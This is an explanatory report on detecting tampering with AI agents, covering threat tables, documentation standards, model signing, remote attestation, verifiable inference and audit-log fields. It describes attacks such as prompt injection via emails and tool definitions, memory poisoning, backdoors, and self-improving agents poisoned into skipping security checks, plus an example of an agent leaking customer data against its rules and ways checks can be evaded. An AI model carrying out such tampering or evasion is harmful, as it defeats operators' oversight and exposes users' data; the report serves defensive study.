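# Documentation and transparency in detecting tampering with AI agents

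## What can be tampered with, and what it takes to detect it

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can read a mailbox, look up an invoice, run a program and send a reply, often before any person has looked at the result. Someone who wants to redirect an agent to their own purposes can tamper with the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory, the documents it reads or the log of what it did. Detecting this tampering takes records of some kind, usually a description of the agent as its operator approved it and a trace of what it then did. It is not fully settled how good those records have to be, or how much an examiner can detect without them.

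The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public consultation on the security of agents in January 2026. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST asked, among other things, which documentation from model developers would help the companies that build agents on their models. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that ordinary security practice still applies but needs adapting.

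### The parts of an agent

In a typical run, a user states a goal. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a message from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, any memory entries and documents that seem relevant, and a list of tools with descriptions. The model returns text. If that text includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the message and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished, and the harness usually writes the log as it goes.

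Each of these parts can change without permission.

| Part | What an unauthorised change might look like | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Someone swaps the file for a retrained copy that behaves normally except in a few cases | Supplier, insider, developer |
| Training data | Someone plants examples that teach the model an unwanted habit | Outsider who publishes where developers collect data, data supplier, insider |
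| System prompt | An extra line tells the agent to copy certain mail to another address | Insider, developer |
| Tools | An update alters a tool's code, or only its description | Supplier, outsider who has broken into the supplier |
| Memory | A false entry ("finance has approved this address") waits for a later task | Outsider, user, the agent itself |
| Retrieved data | A web page, email or uploaded file contains instructions for the agent | Outsider, anyone with upload rights |
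| Harness | A step that asks a person for approval no longer runs | Developer, insider, supplier |
| Credentials | A key with wide permissions replaces a narrow one | Insider, outsider with a stolen password |
| Logs | Entries vanish or change after the event | Insider, a malicious tool, the agent itself |

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five kinds of attacker: an outsider who talks to the agent, an outsider who controls something it reads, a supplier, an insider or developer, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. The list omits the agent itself, which probably belongs on it. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a typical memory store as one that both the host program and the agent write to, with the agent adding an entry whenever an observation seems worth keeping. An agent that has read something false can therefore alter its own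 memory with no attacker present at the time.

One bad tool can also reach several of the parts listed in the table. According to *MalTool* (2026), memory, document store and credentials often sit in the same file system, and an installed tool inherits the agent's access to all of them. If the operator keeps the log there too, the tool can reach it as well. Even a tool with clean code can be malicious. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) discusses attacks in which instructions hidden in a tool's description change which tools the agent uses later.

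*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes agents whose model, harness, plugins, document search and user memory come from different parties. Another company may therefore hold the logs an investigator needs, and it is quite possible that nobody can check all nine rows.

### Tampering, misuse, malfunction and misaligned behaviour

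Tampering is an unauthorised change to any part of an agent or to the records about it. This is close to NIST's glossary definition, which covers intentional, unauthorised modification of a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for secret interference with a system's development. That sense leaves out memory and logs, most of which are created after development ends.

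This report counts it as tampering when an attacker sends the agent an email with hidden instructions (an indirect prompt injection). The case is borderline because the attacker has edited only his own email, but the text becomes part of the agent's retrieved data and works there as a command that nobody with authority gave.

Misuse is the use of an unaltered agent for a purpose that its operator or provider does not allow. Sometimes the operator is the one misusing the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes deployments, such as romance-scam agents, whose whole purpose is to cause harm. Such an agent matches its operator's design, so a search for unauthorised changes would find none.

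An unaltered agent can also cause harm that no person intended, through malfunction or misalignment. In a malfunction, the agent fails because of a bug or an error. In misaligned behaviour, it works competently towards something its developer or operator did not want. Papers define these terms differently. Bengio and colleagues define malfunction broadly enough to include misalignment, while *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides malfunction into misalignment and "pure malfunction". Here, "malfunction" means only the pure kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, and a mistaken system as one that does so unknowingly. The paper uses "know" very loosely and says that its categories overlap. An examiner would also struggle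 to apply this distinction, because logs don't record what a model knew. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) instead separates harmful actions that follow planted instructions from those that come from the agent's own reasoning failures. Records can help with that distinction, although the paper calls both kinds "misaligned".

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department emails the customer list to an address outside the company. An identical email could result from tampering, misuse, a malfunction or misaligned behaviour. It is tampering if somebody uploaded a fake policy document a month ago saying that all customer reports go to an external auditor at that address. It is misuse if an employee who was about to join a competitor asked the agent for the list. It is a malfunction if two contacts had the same surname and the agent picked the wrong one. It is misaligned behaviour if the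 agent had orders to settle a dispute with a client quickly and sent the list to do so, even though the rule against sharing customer data was in its context.

It might also be proper, if the company really had hired that auditor. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in two standard collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and WASP. One of the researchers went through all 45 planted tasks by hand and wrote an innocent scenario for each. For example, an agent preparing a visa application would send someone's passport and bank details to an external address. A detector that looks only at the action therefore can't reliably tell an attack from legitimate work. Since the researcher was looking for innocent readings, the exercise shows that they exist but not how common they are.

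Telling the versions of the email apart requires other records, showing who asked for what, which documents the agent retrieved, and who had put them there and when. These records would identify the fake policy and the disloyal employee. They might not distinguish the malfunction from the misaligned behaviour, and if they neither support nor contradict either account, they cannot settle the question.

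Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested a case similar to the fake-policy one. They planted documents written like company policy in a store shared by three agents, which then put forbidden customer or patient identifiers into their reports. They applied three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure from its log to 64 cases of confirmed harm. The method that searches the log by repeated halving wrongly attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, which is the only result the paper's abstract mentions. The method that reads the whole log at once identified the correct cause in 32 cases and attributed the other 32 to the model. The method that goes through the log step by step returned "ambiguous" every time. A company that trusted the wrong result would retrain its model and leave the planted document in the store.

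Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced any series of session logs that comes from an agent with a poisoned memory. The proof applies only to logs that do not record where a stored document came from, and one remedy they propose is to label outside documents when they are stored. The study is a preprint on small open models, so its rates may not carry over to larger ones, but the problem of missing origins does not depend on model size.

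### Comparing an observation with a reference

All detection compares an observation, such as a file, a log entry or a reply to a test question, with a reference. The reference may be a reference description, meaning a documented statement, with versions, of what the authorised agent consists of and may do, or something cruder, such as last month's behaviour or a rule that customer data stays in the company. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot identify a deviation without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do. That seems right for misuse, but it is too strong for some kinds of tampering, because two records of the same event can reveal a problem if they conflict. For example, if the mail server lists three sent messages and the agent's log lists two, something is wrong regardless of what the agent was permitted to do.

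The mail server's list helps only because the agent cannot edit it. An observation that the tamperer controls is worth very little. Someone who has altered the harness can make it write a clean log, and asking an altered agent whether it has been altered is useless. The reference that observations are compared with needs the same protection, since an attacker who can rewrite it will make it match them.

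A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits for an input of any size, and changing one comma in a system prompt changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator who stores the hash of the approved prompt in a safe place can therefore recompute it later to check whether the text has changed. If the hash is stored with the prompt, an intruder who changes the prompt can replace the hash too.

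To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. An intruder without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered version. The check does not show that the file is safe, because a supplier can validly sign a poisoned tool, and so can a thief who has the key.

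Both tools suit parts that stay fixed between releases, such as weights, system prompt and harness. Memory and retrieved data change daily, so they have no single correct hash, and the reference has to state who may write what. Logs also keep growing, but they can be checked with chains of hashes.

### Four things detection can mean

People speak of detecting tampering when they may mean any of four achievements, and the evidence each one takes is different.

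Noticing that something is wrong is the easiest. A single mismatch will do, like the third message on the mail server.

To find which part was altered, the examiner needs separate records of each part. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) attributes wrong diagnoses to incident records that contain only the final answer or action and omit the memory, document or tool output behind it. If the examiner can rerun the agent, experiments can make up for some of what the log lacks. Ahad and colleagues removed stored documents one at a time and reran the agents until the harm stopped. This method identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios in which the harm could be reproduced, and flagged no document in 14 clean scenarios.

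The records needed to establish who made the change usually lie outside the agent, in login histories and customer accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes how the owner of an attacked server sees the requests and the target of a scam sees an invented persona, but neither sees the account behind the agent. Who acted and why are separate findings, and *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents with autonomous agents, gives each its own confidence grade.

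Showing that no change occurred is by far the hardest task. A matching hash for the weights shows only that the weights matched the reference when they were checked. One mismatch is enough to prove a change, but ruling one out requires a trustworthy reference for every part of the agent and observations that cover the whole period, including any time when someone could have made a change and undone it. A lack of alerts from a detector is no substitute for this evidence unless the examiner knows how often the detector misses changes.

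A detector can miss tampering or raise a false alarm when there was none. The document-removal test had 3 misses in 24 tampered scenarios and no false alarms in 14 clean ones, but with so few clean scenarios, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 19 per cent would still raise none about one time in twenty. Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because tampering is presumably rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 runs involve tampering, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean runs. That produces about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

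### Levels of access

How much an examiner can observe depends on the access the agent's owners provide. Black-box access lets the examiner only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

The literature uses "grey-box" for access between white-box and black-box, but with at least two meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to an investigator who has the prompts, logs, document stores and tool traces but not the weights, which is the usual position of a company that runs its agent on somebody else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to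 possible next words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs, documentation, source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This is clearer, because an investigator can have access to the model or to the records without having both.

An examiner who has only the weights cannot find the fake policy document in the accounts department, because it is not in the weights. An examiner who can only query the model but has the complete logs and the document store has a fair chance of finding it. Nearly the reverse is true of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour built into the model that appears only when a particular input is present. The logs may hold no trace of the backdoor until somebody uses that input, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding it.

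## Documenting the authorised agent and proving that it is the one running

An operator can compare an agent with its approved state only if somebody has written that state down. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. The first is that the deployed agent is the one they documented. To test that claim, Zhao wants every run to record identifiers for the model, the tool schemas (the formal definitions of what each tool does and which inputs it accepts) and each control, such as an approval gate. An examiner then checks all of these against the versions in force at the time, since a matching model name alone would be weak evidence for the claim.

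### What the description has to contain

Comparing an agent with its reference description reveals a change only if the change contradicts an entry in the description. Almost nothing an intruder might do would contradict an entry as general as "The agent answers supplier queries."

The description needs to include the model's exact version and a hash of every weight file, because a supplier can change the weights without changing the model's name. It also needs to record where the training data came from, who processed it, and a hash of the final set. A weight hash can't expose planted training examples, because they alter the model before the final weights exist. The operator should keep both a hash of the system prompt, for quick checks, and the full text, so that an examiner can see what changed. Each tool needs one entry for its code and another for the definition that the model reads,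 since either can change alone.

Permissions, memory and approvals are rules more than files, so the description has to state which accounts and data the agent's credentials give access to, who may write to its memory and how long entries stay there, which actions need a person's consent, and which software enforces that. It also needs a history of authorised changes, with the date, the approver, and the old and new hash for each. Without that history, an examiner who finds a mismatch can't tell whether it came from an intruder's edit or an authorised update.

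None of this has to be public. A company that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish only the prompt's hash and later show the text to an auditor, who checks it against the hash. If the prompt is short or predictable, the company should add a long random string before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise hash likely texts until one matches.

### Model cards, system cards and bills of materials

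A model card is a short document that accompanies a model and gives its purpose, training, test results and known limits. It is meant for people deciding whether to use the model, so it may well have a version number but no hash. A system card is a longer report that a developer publishes with a major release, covering safety tests and the safeguards around the model as the developer serves it. It can't describe the accounts department's agent, because a customer built that agent later, with its own prompt and tools.

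An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components such as models, datasets and software libraries, in a format such as CycloneDX ML-BOM. If the entries include hashes, a program can check each one against the running system, so this is probably the most useful of these documents for detecting tampering. But it leaves out the rules the agent must follow. For example, it can include the email tool and its version but not the requirement that a person approve messages to outside addresses. The company that deploys the agent has to write down such rules itself, and there is no established format for them.

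NIST's draft standard on AI documentation, AI 300-1, does not supply one. In it, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, offer voluntary templates for documenting datasets and models. They count only the architecture and the parameters as the model. Filters that inspect a model's output fall outside the definition, even if the developer ships them with the model, and so does the rest of the harness. Set against the entries that an agent's reference description needs, the draft's default profile for models looks like this:

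| Entry in the reference description | Field in AI 300-1 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version identifier | Recommended if outsiders can access the model |
| Weight hash | Cryptographic signature | Optional |
| Training-data provenance | Reference to dataset documentation | Recommended |
| System prompt | None | |
| Tool definitions | None | |
| Permissions | None | |
| Memory policy | None | |
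| Approval rules | None | |
| History of authorised changes | Change log, for the model only | Optional |

The draft requires enough information to determine whether a given model is the one the document describes. An examiner wants to make this comparison, but the signature that would make it reliable is optional, and the requirement covers only the model, not the rest of the agent.

Amironesei and Dunietz give three reasons: they consider documentation practice for whole systems less mature, they found little literature for a standard to build on, and they saw no principled way to include some components and exclude others. These are decent reasons for a standards body to wait, but they leave a company able to conform fully without documenting its approval rules and tool permissions. The company may add its own fields, but there is no agreement on what those should contain, so a buyer could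 not use them to compare two suppliers.

Before the July draft appeared, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked NIST for more guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. In September Zhao sent NIST a comment proposing that developers document tool schemas together with the model and state what determines whether an action takes effect. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be the final one. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents to NIST's separate consultation on agent security also named promoting standards as a job for government.

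### Signing a model and checking it when it loads

To sign a model, a publisher hashes every file in the model's directory, lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The Model Signing specification from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, defines a format for this that builds on Sigstore, a general framework for signing software. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

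The recipient gets a bundle containing the signed list and the certificate or public key for checking it. According to *Sentry* (2025), the recipient then repeats the hashing and verifies the signature. The recipient must also check whose key it is, since an attacker can sign a poisoned model with their own key.

This check should run when the model loads. If it runs only at download, someone with access to the disk can swap the file afterwards. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes enforcement on the serving side as still manual. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on clusters of servers, verifies a model before the workload using it starts, but only if an operator has labelled that workload.

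A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates around them, so an attacker can alter the templates without invalidating any signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it at run time prevents that attack. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a longer list of what current checks leave out, including software libraries, hardware drivers and the link between a model and its training data.

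Many users of open models don't run the file the developer signed. They run a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The copy is usually made by a third party, who can sign it, but that signature proves only who made the copy. To show that the copy is faithful to the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

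In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders could exactly rebuild the model files in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models. Two repositories contained no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild under the study's protocol, although an outsider could obtain the original weights and the calibration data for up to 148 of them.

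The zero result sounds worse than it is, because the protocol requires a record of the build environment and GGUF has no field for one. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that the files' own metadata was therefore bound to fail. Their rebuilding trial is more informative. They tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four well-documented repositories using the published information, and one came out identical. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact precision of each block of weights, seven of the eight matched on one common type of processor and five on another. Even then, they needed the publisher's own calibration file, because recomputing it from the stated text gave different numbers.

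The compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once after a multiplication and an addition, or after each of them. This can slightly change the stored weights. If rebuilds differ even without tampering, a verifier has to tolerate some differences and can miss tampering that falls within that tolerance. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small changes scattered over up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights could stay below the detection threshold, and the statistical test missed a targeted edit. In their main comparison, fixing the compiler setting made the rebuilds agree, and any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from zero.

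### Attestation, or checking a machine from outside

A customer who uses a model over the internet can't hash its files, so they have to take the operator's word that the load-time check passed. Remote attestation gives the customer a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and which is meant to keep out even the machine's administrator.

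Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for testing models. Its basic steps are these:

1. The environment starts from a software image, and the hardware hashes the firmware and that image. These hashes are the measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that never leaves it. The signed statement also covers a public key that the environment has just generated.
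3. The outsider verifies the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurement with a published log of approved builds. The build steps are public too, so anyone can rebuild the image and check that the log entry belongs to that code.
4. The outsider uses the environment's public key to encrypt what follows, so that no other machine can read the messages.

The public image leaves out the weights, which the model's owner sends encrypted. The environment decrypts and hashes them, and includes the hash in a signed statement. The auditor sends the test program and questions in the same way, which keeps the owner from preparing the model for them. The environment then runs the test and publishes the score with the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.

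When a customer later sends a prompt, the environment first checks that the loaded weights have the audited hash, and it stops if they do not. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and that model's score. The customer learns only the hash of the weights and whatever the answers reveal about them. Schnabl and colleagues concede that someone might still extract a model through its answers.

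The prototype was slow and expensive to run. It ran a compressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a graphics processor (GPU), and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on a GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without the enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7, which is the ratio for processor cores without the enclave. The compressed model was also less accurate, answering 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model.

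Most of that overhead comes from doing without a GPU, and some GPUs now support attestation. Schnabl and colleagues thought that such hardware might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. More recent measurements are much lower, although they cover narrower things. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation of processor and GPU took about 1.2 seconds. In *PAL\*M* (2026), producing signed evidence about a model's answers added 43 to 64 per cent to the time three small models took on a single prompt, but only 4 to 11 per cent over a whole session. The same system can produce evidence about datasets and training, which would help supply the missing link between a model and its data. Ordinary running adds further overhead, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found data transfer between processor and GPU to be an important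 part of it.

Comparing two hashes involves no statistical error, but attestation can fail in other ways. It raises a false alarm when an operator installs a legitimate update and forgets to publish it in the log. It can miss tampering when someone gets past the hardware's protections, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware. It also requires trust in the hardware vendor, which in their prototype was Amazon, the company that also rented out the machines.

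An operator whose agent calls a closed model through a third party's API can attest only its own side. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway, a relay program that forwards the agent's requests to the provider. Verifying the attestation and setting up the encrypted session each took less than 5 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, while a typical request took more than 3 seconds. The resulting evidence covers the path the request took but can't establish which weights the provider ran.

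### Proof without trusted hardware

Verifiable inference is an attempt to prove mathematically that the authorised model is the one running. Statistical tests on a model's output can catch some substitutions, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that they fail when the provider substitutes a cheaper model only occasionally. In Song's design, the provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights, number formats and hidden prompts without revealing them. After each answer, a background program proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are consistent with the commitment.

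If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. At σ = 0.5, ten checks would miss about one time in a thousand. Song uses 105 because a dishonest provider could privately generate many proofs and submit only one that passes. The design allows for 2^64 such attempts, which gives the provider a 2^64 × 0.5^105 = 2^−41 chance of success, or about one in two trillion. Song runs 105 checks in each of three groups, for a total of 315.

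Under the default setting, a provider can get just under half of the work wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving effort. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as routing a request to a cheaper model, affects nearly the whole calculation. That is plausible for a provider trying to save money. But someone who wants to tamper with an answer may need to change only one sentence, and Song expressly excludes such small changes, along with the truth of anything that outside tools return.

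In calibration tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of calculation. But it is still far from everyday use with a large agent. Proving is slow. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, even in a less demanding mode, though checking a proof of that size took about 10 milliseconds. The work is also a single-author preprint, and it lists part of the secrecy proof for its newest version as unfinished.

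### A changed tool behind an unchanged model

Suppose the accounts agent uses an email tool from an outside supplier. The tool's code can send to any address, but the approved definition, version 1.4, limits recipients to company addresses, and the harness enforces that limit. One night the supplier's server starts offering version 1.5, which has no limit and adds a sentence telling the agent to copy reports to an outside archive. The agent fetches the definition at the start of each session, so it reads the new text the next morning.

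| Check the next morning | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model weights | Matches |
| Publisher's signature on the model | Valid |
| Hash of the system prompt | Matches |
| Attestation of the machine running the model | Matches an approved build |
| Hash of the tool's code | Matches |
| Hash of the tool definition | Does not match version 1.4 |

All six results are correct, and the weights are the approved ones. But the attestation covers the image the machine started from, and the tool definition arrived over the network afterwards. An operator whose reference description covered nothing beyond the model would conclude that nothing had happened.

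The mismatch could come from tampering or from an approved update, so the examiner looks for version 1.5 in the history of authorised changes. If somebody approved it, this is an ordinary update, though perhaps a careless one. If there is no entry, the change was unauthorised, and comparing the two texts shows what it does.

Tool definitions usually arrive as structured text in which the order of the fields has no meaning, so the operator has to put the fields into a fixed order before hashing, or a harmless rearrangement will set off an alarm. If the supplier's server runs another version in the morning and goes back to version 1.4 at noon, a check in the afternoon will find nothing wrong. The identifiers therefore have to be in the record of each run, since, as Zhao points out, only that record shows what an agent did, while a configuration can show what it could do.

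### When the reference itself is bad

A match shows that the running agent is the one somebody approved. If that agent was already compromised when it was approved, the check will still pass.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an extreme version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose an attacker alters a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into a program a machine can run, so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also makes the compiler insert both of these alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the compiler's source code to its clean original. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't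 trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Nobody who uses modern software can follow that rule. Rebuilding with a second, unrelated compiler may expose the alteration, provided the second compiler doesn't contain it too. Checking a hash won't expose it if the reference hash came from the altered compiler.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) put a coding agent in the compiler's place. They studied three published research agents that improve themselves by working through a benchmark, or set of practice tasks, and then rewriting their own instructions or tools based on the results. The underlying model stays fixed. The attacker controls only the practice tasks, not the agent itself.

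In the main experiment, the agents could pass the poisoned tasks only by writing code that skipped a standard security check on web connections. A clean set of tasks was identical except that it did not reward skipping the check. After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, Roesner and Kohno gave them ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which there was no reason to skip the check.

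After every poisoned run, two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, skipped the check in all 30 answers. Agents that had evolved on the clean tasks never skipped it. The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has built-in instructions that discourage changes tailored to particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno produced the effect only after rewriting those instructions, and even then with only one of the three models they tried. The study had one or two runs per setting, so it shows that such contamination can happen but gives little idea of how often.

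After the poisoned tasks, one contaminated version of each agent continued to evolve on clean tasks, but still skipped the check in 28 to 30 of 30 answers. A general security benchmark made hardly any difference (27 to 30). Tasks designed with knowledge of the original poisoning helped, but they removed the bad instruction entirely from only one of the three agents.

The weight hash would have matched throughout, since nobody changed the model. If an operator had signed a contaminated version of the agent as the approved release, the hashes of its instructions and tools would have matched too.

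Unlike the back door in Thompson's compiler, which was absent from the source code, these agents' back doors were in readable instructions or tool code, which makes the defender's job easier. A history of changes would show when they appeared, and Roesner and Kohno expect that ordinary code review would find them easily.

Somebody still has to recognise an insecure change as a problem. SICA's review committee of three model-based reviewers let the change through. In a further test, Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer instructed to veto anything insecure. It approved the practice in the first round, on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tasks, and objected in the second.

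Before any self-improvement, the agents never skipped the check on a further set of ordinary tasks. An operator who had kept the first version's files and description would therefore have had a sound reference for comparison and a clean agent to restore.

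## What a record of behaviour, data access and outputs must contain

A reference description shows what an agent was supposed to be, but an examiner needs a run record to find out what it did on a particular occasion. A run record logs one run's inputs, data access, tool calls, approvals and outputs. Common frameworks for building agents already write some kind of log, but even a very long log can lack the field an examiner needs.

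### From visibility measures to audit records

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, describes three measures, mainly for companies that run agents on behalf of users. An agent identifier marks an output as the work of an agent, or of one particular agent. In a request to a bank's software, the identifier could be a header with an attached "agent card" that lists the developer, the user and the agent's permissions. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can stop them. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later study.

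An identifier lets a bank trace a suspicious transfer to the company running the agent. Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap, because a program has to decide at once. Monitoring doesn't require storing the data, which suits customers who worry about confidentiality, but without logs, nobody can go back and examine what the monitor missed, including harms that nobody recognised at the time.

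Chan and colleagues left open how much detail a log should hold, since detailed logs cost more and expose more about users. In a blog post also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan suggested that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a tool, without the precise inputs and outputs. That is enough to measure how widely people use agents, but usually too little to detect misuse, because the entry "called customer database, 14:02" looks the same whether the agent fetched one address or copied the whole list.

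### Five conditions for a usable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor should be able to give and works backwards to the conditions needed to reach it. A full verdict has five parts, each of which needs its own condition: the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration.

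| Condition | What the auditor can then establish | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, including retries and approvals | Share of phases observed; total length of the unobserved ones |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
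| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused it | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record unnoticed | Level of protection (none, append-only, hash-chained or signed); time needed to verify it |

In an invented run, 18 of 20 relevant actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 18/20, or 0.9. If reconstructing an action takes four fields (tool, arguments, result and time) and the log keeps only the tool and the time, record fidelity, the average share of those fields kept across the 18 logged actions, is 2/4, or 0.5. An operator who looked only at coverage would be satisfied with this log, even though it omits the arguments and so doesn't show where any email was sent.

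Nian and colleagues illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the email that went out, the run looks ordinary, and an auditor can't tell whether the second version fixed the problem or got round the check.

Coverage is a share of all the actions that happened, and the log can't supply that total. A researcher who builds a test knows the total, but an investigator after an incident has to get it from somewhere else, such as the mail server. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with phases, because a log without an approval could mean that nobody gave one or that nobody recorded it. These measures are therefore probably more useful for testing a logging system before deployment than for judging its records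 afterwards. The paper requires every main measure to reach a threshold before a run counts as auditable, but gives no guidance on setting the thresholds.

### When one field is missing

Nian and colleagues define policy checkability only for structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "the email tool requires prior approval". Checking a record against such a rule can give three results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell.

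The paper's central proposition is that a policy is decidable only if the auditor can recover every field it requires from the steps that bear on it. If even one required field is missing from all of those steps, the policy is undecidable.

The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. The result matters in practice because log formats are fixed in advance. If a format has no field for approvals, every rule about approvals is undecidable in every run, and logging more events in that format won't help.

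The converse of the proposition doesn't hold, because a log can have an approval field but lack the entry for a particular email, which leaves that email undecidable. The definition is also too strict if read literally. If a policy requires both a company recipient and an approval, an email to an outside address breaks it whether or not it was approved. Yet when the approval is missing from the log, the definition makes the case undecidable unless the operator splits the policy into two rules. Even a complete set of fields doesn't settle whether a rule like "never disclose anything that could identify a customer" was broken, since somebody has to judge what the text means.

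### The fields

A record of the accounts department's agent would need at least the following to expose the kinds of tampering and misuse described so far.

| Area | Field | What could go unseen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tool calls with full arguments | A report goes to an outside address instead of a colleague |
| Behaviour | Version of each tool definition | A supplier changes the definition for one morning |
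| Behaviour | Tool results | A tampered tool falsely reports that an address has approval |
| Behaviour | Blocked attempts and retries | An employee repeats a forbidden request until one version succeeds |
| Behaviour | Approvals, with approver, time and approved arguments | Somebody uses consent for one recipient to send to another |
| Behaviour | Delegation, back to the person who started the task | An employee obtains restricted data through a colleague's agent |
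| Behaviour | New memory entries | A false entry from one task redirects a later one |
| Data access | Source and version, and who added it | An outsider plants a fake policy document |
| Data access | Query | An employee exports all customers during a task about one |
| Data access | Returned content, or its hash | Someone alters a document and restores it after the agent has read it |
| Data access | Authority: the account and permission used | A thief works with a stolen key |
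| Output | Full context sent to the model | An extra instruction appears in a single run |
| Output | Model version | A supplier substitutes a retrained model |
| Output | Sampling settings | Someone changes a setting that makes certain words less likely |
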